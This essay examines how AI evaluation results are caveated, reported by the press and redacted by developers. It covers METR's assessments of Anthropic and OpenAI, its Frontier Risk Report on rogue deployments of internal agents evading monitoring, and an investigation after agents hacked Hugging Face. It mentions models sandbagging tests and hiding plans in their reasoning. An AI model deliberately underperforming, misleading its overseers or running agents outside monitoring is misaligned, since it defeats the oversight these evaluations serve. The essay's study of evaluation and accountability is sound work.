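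The policy does less to keep chance from distorting scores, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, the opposite of what one would expect. With one run of each, readers can't tell whether a little reasoning really lowers the score. Repeats would be expensive, since the Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Those costs already exceed the policy's limit of $10,000 per run, so the foundation has either made an exception for Astra or not updated the rule.

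Epoch AI gives every model the same prompt and a limit of a million tokens per problem. It keeps a dated list of changes to the test and accepts a run if no more than 2% of the problems fail for technical reasons. In January 2026 it found faults in two of the hardest problems. It regraded the old answers to one and disclosed that, for the other, it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. A weaker model could therefore have missed credit it deserved for one problem, worth about two percentage points in a set of 48.

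After the Llama 4 dispute, Arena announced that it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. Companies also revise their own announcements, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that the industry needs a norm of reporting what changed in the test whenever a score changes. Such an explanation would have spared OpenAI some suspicion in September. Epoch already reports these changes for FrontierMath.

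Models now score far higher than the results that caused the arguments of 2024 and 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems on the hardest FrontierMath tier, a score of 97.6% with a 95% interval from about 87% to nearly 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own features switched on.

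The o3 preview's score of 87.5% overstated the performance of the model customers could use in April 2025, so anyone choosing a product that spring would have been better off without it. The score was still a good early sign of where models were heading, and anyone forecasting AI progress would have been worse off waiting for the lower figure.

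## Whether readers take in the caveats

When ARC Prize published o3's 82% result, it explained at length why nobody should repeat the figure. Publishing early and stating the limits works only if the people who use the number take those limits into account. Journalists can leave the caveats out of a story, and readers can see them and ignore them. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly with health research and official statistics.

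### Labels and explanations

A preprint is a paper that scientists post online before other experts have reviewed it, so it resembles a provisional test result. *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), by Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle, reports five studies in Germany and the United States in which people who weren't scientists rated the credibility of research presented as either a preprint or a peer-reviewed article. In the first two studies, the word "preprint" made no detectable difference. In the next two, the researchers added an explanation of peer review, and participants found the preprints less credible. A shorter explanation had the same effect in the fifth study.

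The bare label "preprint" probably failed because few people know what it means. *Public understanding of preprints* analyzes more than 1,700 definitions of the word, written by US citizens and students who had seen it in a news story. About one person in five gave a definition that scholars would accept. Some took a preprint for a rough draft, which is partly right, but others thought it meant plagiarized or reprinted material. *Preprints in times of COVID19* argues that the word misleads because it implies that someone will print the paper. It suggests plainer labels such as "Unrefereed manuscript".

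MLPerf uses "preview" for a reviewed score from an unreleased machine, while ARC Prize's leaderboard uses it for an unofficial score. A buyer who knows only one of these meanings may misunderstand results that use the other.

Even a good explanation may make readers trust a figure a little less without helping them understand what is wrong with it. *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, which presents a checklist for judging preprints, says that one paragraph of explanation can change how credible people find a result, but that it is uncertain whether they understand the concepts. To interpret o3's 82%, for example, readers needed to know that the score left out most of the puzzles, probably the harder ones.

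### Ranges and trust

Some people who publish figures fear that readers will dismiss a number if they learn how uncertain it is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people and figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some participants saw a range next to the number. Others read a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be higher or lower.

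Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from the verbal warnings. The range may have reduced trust less because it shows readers how far off the figure might be, which they have to guess from a vague sentence.

This is encouraging for evaluators who want to publish their margins of error. But the experiments measured trust and perceived uncertainty, so they don't show whether people who see a range make better decisions or remember it a week later.

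### Caution in press releases

Most people hear about a study through the news. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Rachel Adams and colleagues tested how well news stories preserve the caution in press releases. They worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 health press releases to four groups. In one group, the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence, with cautious wording for studies that had found only a correlation. The second group got an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third got both changes, and the fourth got neither. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

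| Share of news stories with | Releases that had the feature vs. those that didn't | Releases assigned the feature vs. the others |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 60% vs. 32% | 56% vs. 52% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 67% vs. 39% | 62% vs. 60% |
| An explicit caveat | 20% vs. 0% | 15% vs. 10% |

The last column shows the results of the true experiment. The differences there are small because press officers often wrote cautiously even when they weren't assigned to, and only the headline result was statistically significant. The differences in the middle column are much larger, but they are correlations, which could arise if, for example, careful press offices deal mostly with careful journalists.

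The study found no sign that cautious wording reduced a release's news coverage. When a release contained a separate caveat, four out of five stories left it out. Journalists copied the wording of the main claim much more often. This suggests that evaluators should put a limit in the main claim, where it is more likely to be reported than in a separate sentence.

### METR's "twice as fast"

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after working with the company's internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

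METR called this estimate highly uncertain and wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The evaluators added that they still disagreed among themselves and that the estimate was the view of most of the project's staff, according to the German translation of METR's text reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

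METR also reported that the single index Anthropic builds from its benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index, while the range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgment about the company's real pace, based partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version.

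METR's range runs from 1.3 to three times the old rate, so a year's worth of progress could take anywhere from about nine months to four. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and that it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. METR's best estimate falls almost exactly on that threshold, and its range extends well to either side. A reader who sees only "twice as fast" would conclude that Anthropic has reached the threshold, when the range shows that it may not have.

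Three news reports, two from international agencies and one from the Argentine site Infobae, treated METR's qualifications differently:

| METR's qualification | Associated Press | Reuters | Infobae |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Around" twice | Opening and body | Headline and opening ("nearly"), body | Opening ("almost") and body, but not the headline |
| Well-specified tasks only | Eighth paragraph | Fourth paragraph | Third paragraph |
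| Range of 1.3 to 3 | Missing | Fifth paragraph, as 1.5 or 2.5 | Third paragraph |
| Disagreement in the team | 13th paragraph | Missing | Body, but only as doubts about the evidence |

The Associated Press story, which the news aggregator NewsBreak and the broadcaster NDTV carried, had the headline "Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says". The headline contains no number that a caveat could apply to. The story opens by describing Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year ago, which is broader than METR's claim. A company could double its pace on coding problems with checkable answers but improve much more slowly at other tasks, such as managing a long project.

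The body of the AP story is better. It describes the report as "peppered with caveats" and clearly explains the difference between well-specified and "messy" tasks, though only in the 19th paragraph. It also mentions the disagreement inside METR but omits the range, so readers can't tell whether the staff were arguing over 1.9 and 2.1 or over 1.3 and 3.

AP also seems to have garbled one caveat. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. AP wrote that Anthropic may have "understated its previous progress", as if the company had misreported it.

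Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) hedges in its headline with "nearly", but the word suggests a figure just under two, and METR's range extends well above that. The story quotes METR's sentence about well-specified tasks in full. It gives the ends of the range as 1.5 and 2.5, while thezvi, Rodriguez and Infobae all give 1.3 and 3. METR may have changed the numbers after Reuters saw a draft, or Reuters may have made a mistake. Either way, Reuters' readers would think the estimate more precise than METR did.

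Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) has the bluntest headline of the three, with the claim that the company's models now advance at twice their former speed. But the third paragraph gives the task limit, the range and METR's warning about uncertainty. Later paragraphs add that the index might overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, or understate it if more of the research is automated. Readers of the whole article would understand METR's estimate well, but they would learn less about its uncertainty from the headline alone than from Reuters' headline.

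All three stories simplified METR's estimate without seriously misleading anyone who read to the end. AP left out the range, which was the most serious omission because its readers didn't learn that the speedup might be fairly modest or much larger than reported.

### What happened to the story afterwards

The wording got worse as other outlets shortened the agency stories. KSL, a news outlet in Utah, wrote in a bullet point above *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". That is different from saying that development is twice as fast. A car that goes from 30 to 60 miles an hour has doubled its speed, but not necessarily its acceleration. KSL also cut AP's clause about the disagreement inside METR.

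CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* appears to be an earlier version of the Reuters story. It includes neither the range nor the task limit. It describes only one number as uncertain, METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, so a reader could reasonably assume the doubling was reliable.

Rodriguez had room for the details and kept both the range and the limit to tasks "that we can easily measure". But the first section is headed "AI is now building AI twice as fast", which turns a finding about one company into one about the whole field. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* similarly lists "Pace of progress has doubled" as a takeaway, with the index's confidence interval underneath.

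A memorable number can also draw attention away from its caveats. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. Reuters and Infobae reported METR's doubts. The Indian Express listed the figure under "Employees seeing productivity boost", where only the words "informal" and "self-reported" hint at its weakness.

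Full caveats don't guarantee a careful reading either. The German page reprints METR's account of its uncertainty at length, but above it the editor, Patrick Wood, says he is changing his own estimate of how often AI capabilities double from every 3.1 months to every 3.0, partly because METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times. METR's estimate might be off by a third or more, so it can't justify a change of a tenth of a month.

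### Ranges, conditions and plain labels

The METR coverage fits the pattern in the health trial. METR's main claim included the phrase "well-specified tasks", and all three stories kept it. The range came in the next sentence, and two stories printed it, one with different numbers. The disagreement within the team appeared further from the claim, and only AP reported it clearly. Three stories are far too few to prove anything, but an evaluator loses nothing by putting the most important limit in the main claim and the range next to the number.

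METR has not always shown the uncertainty alongside its estimates. Lee points out that visitors to its chart of time horizons had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to see the very wide interval around the estimate. A journalist who copied the chart would have left out the interval.

Evaluators should also say what kind of range they are giving. METR's phrase "We would not be surprised" doesn't specify how likely the true value is to lie between 1.3 and 3, and people interpreted the range differently. Thezvi called it a confidence interval, while Infobae and Rodriguez treated 1.3 and 3 as the limits of what was possible. METR could have avoided this by giving a probability, for instance that it was 80% sure the true figure lay inside the range.

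A condition helps readers most when they can see how much the result depends on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for tasks that the model completes half the time. At an 80% success rate, the estimate drops to 27 minutes. Readers can understand the first figure better from the second than from a general warning about reliability. The word "some" in the headline also conveys part of the limit.

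People often miss this condition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that alarmed readers of a later version of the chart overlooked both the 50% success rate and the limit to software tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes a similar complaint about METR's original time-horizon study, which many people took as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years.

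METR could have treated its warning about Anthropic's slow early progress in the same way. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If the early pace was unusually slow and a normal one would have been 14 points, the speedup is about 1.4 times instead of 2. An example like this would have made AP less likely to misunderstand the caveat.

The limit to well-specified tasks is harder to quantify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends imply. If Naam is right, "well-specified tasks" is the most important qualification in METR's estimate, and a headline that drops it changes the estimate's meaning more than one that drops "around".

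Readers can miss a caveat even when it is stated plainly. An early experiment found that AI slowed experienced software developers by about 20%. In February, METR (2026) announced that a new experiment on how much AI speeds up developers had produced "an unreliable signal". Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thought their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, found posts that still presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. These posts overstated the strength of the evidence and, if METR was right about the missing developers, may also have understated the benefit.

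METR (2025) said it tried to prevent predictable misreadings of its earlier experiment without bending the results to fit its own view of the world, and called this a tricky balance. An evaluator that stresses only the conclusion it considers correct may hide evidence for a different one. If it gives every possible limitation equal weight, readers cannot tell which ones could overturn the result.

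Nobody seems to have tested this advice on AI results. The experiments described above used preprints, official statistics and health news, and people may read a benchmark score differently, especially if they are excited or frightened by AI. Repeating the press-release trial with AI results would be difficult, since it needed 312 releases and METR lists only 15 evaluation reports.

A test on readers would be much easier. An evaluator could show each of a thousand people one of several versions of the same finding, such as "twice as fast", "1.3 to 3 times as fast" and "twice as fast on tasks that a computer can grade". It could then ask how likely the true speedup is to be below 1.5 times, and whether they expect the same speedup on work that is hard to grade. Asking again a week later would show whether people remember the range or only a single number.

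## Who decides what is left out

The company whose AI is being tested often has a say in what evidence readers see. The agreement it signs with the tester before testing starts usually settles how much it can remove. METR has worked under several such agreements since 2025. Companies have given up much of their control over its conclusions in that time, though not steadily, but they have kept more control over the evidence. Some of the heaviest cuts came in a report whose conclusions METR was free to publish.

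### OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and sent the company an interim report on 1 August 2025. METR published its evaluation on 7 August, after OpenAI had reviewed the public version.

METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They covered details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on the interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

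The checklist was probably the most important omission for readers. A dangerous model could get a low score by failing on purpose, and its written reasoning could be misleading if the developer had trained it badly. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be failing on purpose. But only OpenAI knew some facts about the model, and its answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Without the exact wording, readers can't tell how strong an assurance each answer gave. For instance, "We did not train the model to hide its plans" would be a weaker assurance than "we never rewarded or punished the model for anything in its reasoning".

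When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these teams would check only for confidential material and would not interfere with METR's conclusions about safety. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

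The informal understanding has not been tested by an alarming conclusion. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to use its legal right to block them. If METR had concluded from internal incident reports that the model was too dangerous to release, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to block that conclusion, and the public might never have learned of it. Several reports in which a company changed nothing important are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an alarming one.

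### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a freer arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which pooled evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

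Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which nonpublic facts about itself METR could disclose, and could have a fact removed or made anonymous.

METR wrote the public report from the material that was left. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments, but no company could veto the report.

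Under these terms, a company could stop METR from publishing facts about it, but could not control what METR concluded from them. Suppose a company had told METR that its monitoring software checked only 60% of its agents' actions. The company could have blocked publication of that figure, but METR could still have concluded that monitoring in the industry had serious gaps.

METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR admits that judging what was important was subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark where. Readers therefore saw a somewhat weaker case than METR did, even though the statement was accurate by METR's standard.

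METR also made cuts of its own, sometimes dropping an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR describes cutting only unflattering claims for being weak and irrelevant, though a careful editor might cut flattering ones for the same reasons. If an evaluator drops some of its weak criticisms and keeps all of its weak praise, the report becomes too favorable, even if each cut was reasonable.

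METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. One commenter on the post thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary exercise, since METR couldn't have produced a report without the companies' data and any of them could have kept selling its models without taking part.

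### What silent exit hides

Until a company approved the nonpublic information that METR wanted to use, it could also leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR prepared the private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could read its own report and then decide whether to stay.

This timing could bias what readers see. Suppose 100 companies take part in exercises like this one, and 30 of them get alarming private reports. Half of those 30 then leave, as do 7 of the other 70, for unrelated reasons. Readers would hear about the remaining 78 companies, of which 15 (19%) had alarming results, compared with 30% of the companies METR assessed.

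If companies had to commit before reading their private reports, the two groups would leave at more similar rates and the published share would stay closer to 30%. Some bias would remain, because a company with poor monitoring may already know its monitoring is poor.

Because the report names only four companies, a single departure could have skewed its conclusion about the industry. If five had joined and the one with the worst security had left, the report would have looked just as complete but could have been too reassuring. Readers can't rule this out. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments, and Amazon is not in the report. The listing may well refer to separate work, and there is no evidence that Amazon joined this pilot and quit. But under the pilot's terms, outsiders would see the same thing either way. Even inside METR, few people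 might know, because under the policy described in METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn which developer they are working with on an unreleased model.

A company's right to withdraw can affect the report even if every company stays, because an evaluator that knows a company can leave unnoticed has a reason to concede a disputed fact. The company loses this leverage once it has approved its information, so any pressure is likely to come at the approval stage rather than in the final week, when the companies are reading the draft.

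METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and some companies might have refused to join unless they could withdraw. It could reduce the bias next time by moving the withdrawal deadline to before the private reports. It could also publish how many companies started and how many finished, though there are so few leading developers that readers could probably guess which ones had left.

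A company will also find it harder to withdraw unnoticed if the exercise is repeated. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. If one of the first four companies is missing from it, readers will ask why, though they still won't know whether the company declined to join or left after reading its report.

### OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face investigation

A redaction statement also leaves out some kinds of influence. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI removed nonpublic information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said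 that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

In the GPT-5 case, Sato could say that the redactions had not affected the tone, but here the investigators acknowledged that OpenAI's feedback had affected it. Changing "a serious failure of oversight" to "a gap in oversight" could change what a journalist writes, yet a statement about removed information wouldn't cover it because no facts are removed. The investigators disclosed the edits. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped what they wrote and redacted.

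The investigators' access to the evidence may have mattered more than the edits. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records, and the rest would have been kept from the public without any redactions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability.

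### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

METR had tested Anthropic's models for years and had also reviewed risk reports the company wrote itself. In October 2025 METR judged that the redactions in one report were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR (2026) was much harsher about a later report, writing in May 2026 that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

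According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given METR a nonpublic supplement with the list of survey questions, along with an internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster research. METR saw this confidential evidence and still criticized the company in public. Readers could compare that criticism with Anthropic's own published argument.

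In November 2026, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which produced the "twice as fast" estimate. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could also publish its overall conclusions about risk.

Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other AI developers. McCandlish later defended this reason. METR responded with a table of the key evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. According to the German reprint on uncutnews.ch, the table and other explanations in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide.

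A table like this is more useful than a single statement at the top of a report. It can show which conclusions have lost their support, so readers can doubt those and keep their confidence in the rest. Here is roughly what an outsider can still check:

| METR's finding | What readers can see | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The estimate, its confidence interval, and codenames and training dates for unreleased models | Whether it fits Anthropic's own earlier figure of 1.7 |
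| AI caused about 80% of the speedup | The estimate, a warning that it is very uncertain, and results of informal staff polls | Very little |
| No major bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | The conclusion and METR's low confidence in it | Very little, because Anthropic removed the analysis |
| Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the speedup | The public report and METR's verdict | Only the public half of the comparison |

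The benchmark finding is the easiest to test. Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

Much of the argument depends on those three models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can check the scores by running the same benchmarks, though the released versions may differ from the ones METR saw scores for. Until then, readers depend on Anthropic's scores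 and on METR's judgment that they are reliable.

The conclusion about bottlenecks matters more for the coming year, but it is harder for readers to evaluate. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. Thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. A specialist in chip supply who read that analysis might have found a mistake in METR's reasoning or made the conclusion much firmer.

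The redactions do more harm because METR was uncertain about the evidence. If the hidden evidence had been clear, readers would lose fairly little by relying on an honest summary. But METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Second opinions are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, and here nobody else could give one. METR conceded that, on such an important question, the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR would like. KSL adds that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the speedup.

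Anthropic had less power over METR's conclusions than OpenAI had over those about GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the Anthropic report is harder to check in important places, partly because METR had seen more. An evaluator that tests a model from outside can publish most of its results because it produced them. One that spends 11 weeks with a company's internal data will base its conclusions on the company's secrets, which the company will want removed from the report. Deeper access can therefore lead to better-informed conclusions while leaving less evidence that outsiders can use.

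### The fight over editorial control

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more independence in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organizations, set out its members' minimum conditions in an open letter that month: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Retaliation could be as simple as not inviting an evaluator back. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" because they have no uniform rules to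 rely on.

In private, the companies were asking for more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters reported on 13 October that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

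Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, but other evidence supports much of their account. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic only partly denied the account, saying that the description did not fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

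OpenAI told Reuters that it would remove confidential information from reports but was not seeking approval over their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This power is narrower than a veto, but a company can still use it to weaken a report. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the facts that show how dangerous a model is may also be trade secrets. If the company removes those facts, readers can easily dismiss the finding they support.

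On 14 October METR published its own principles, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Disclosing limits on access would help in cases like the Hugging Face investigation, where the missing transcripts mattered at least as much as anything OpenAI removed from the text.

### Anthropic's three tiers

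A day later Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. The third level adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second.

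METR was the only evaluator at the third level. Six of its staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The right to object gives Anthropic a reason to keep its redactions modest, since a respected evaluator's complaint would be embarrassing. This incentive is weaker when the redaction is hard to describe. METR could say "we think Anthropic should have let us publish one more figure", but readers couldn't judge the dispute without knowing roughly what the figure measured.

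Two news accounts differ on what Anthropic can redact. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters instead lists these three as material that METR can't see, and describes the permitted redactions only as "narrowly defined".

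If UA.News is right and Anthropic reads the categories strictly, Anthropic couldn't use them to repeat many of the cuts it made in November. For example, an estimate of how much AI contributed to faster research is neither customer data nor a detail of a model's architecture. But METR's November report does not show how Anthropic will apply the new terms. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that work on the report was separate from Anthropic's program for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within the company, and had begun well before it.

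Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access but less authority. A bank can't choose its regulator or end an inspection because it dislikes the results, whereas Anthropic picks its evaluators and decides which tier they belong in.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was at the first level. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable, since Anthropic needs to know that a new evaluator can keep secrets. But the trial also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid annoying the company during the review that will decide whether it moves up. Anthropic could remove much of that incentive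 by stating in advance what an evaluator has to do to move up, such as handling confidential data for three months without a leak.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that embedded evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organizations, all of them with narrower access than that. Their terms also differ from one another:

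| Organization | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff; redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
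| Goodfire | Analyze what happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's agreement looks the least like an independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish what it learns as the work goes on. thezvi compares this to contract work, though he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Goodfire would probably have been more interested in that deal if it wanted only OpenAI's money.

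Transluce's limit on internal-only models could hide the results that matter most, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased and the public has no other way to learn about them. A second assessment, planned for early 2027 and expected to last about eight weeks, should give Transluce broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

METR can choose what to look for within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behavior broadly, including a company's internal incidents. The two had reached only a preliminary agreement on a second project, a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring. Limiting the scope can keep embarrassing behavior out of a report as effectively as redacting it, because the evaluator never finds it.

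Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI and publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess, which is valuable because OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

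### Apollo's attestation rule

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off one of its monitoring systems for two weeks. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the system's logs and publish what it finds. If it can't get the logs, it can still report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

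A good argument for some check of this kind is that engineers can be mistaken, or repeat rumors about teams they have never worked in, and a company should have a chance to correct them. A refused attestation is also visible to the public, unlike a silent exit. But readers would learn little from the refusal unless Apollo could also say what the statement was about. A regulator who read "OpenAI declined to confirm one claim about its monitoring" would at least know where to look.

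OpenAI may have good legal reasons to refuse. California sued the company the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers would presumably hesitate to sign a formal statement that the state could use in court. Even an innocent company might refuse for this reason, so a refusal does not show that the engineer was right.

The rule could also discourage employees from talking. A request for confirmation may reveal who spoke to Apollo, particularly if only a few people knew the fact. Apollo's contact with staff is already limited. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, they have to tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal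 Slack messages, so they can't easily find out informally what employees are worried about.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

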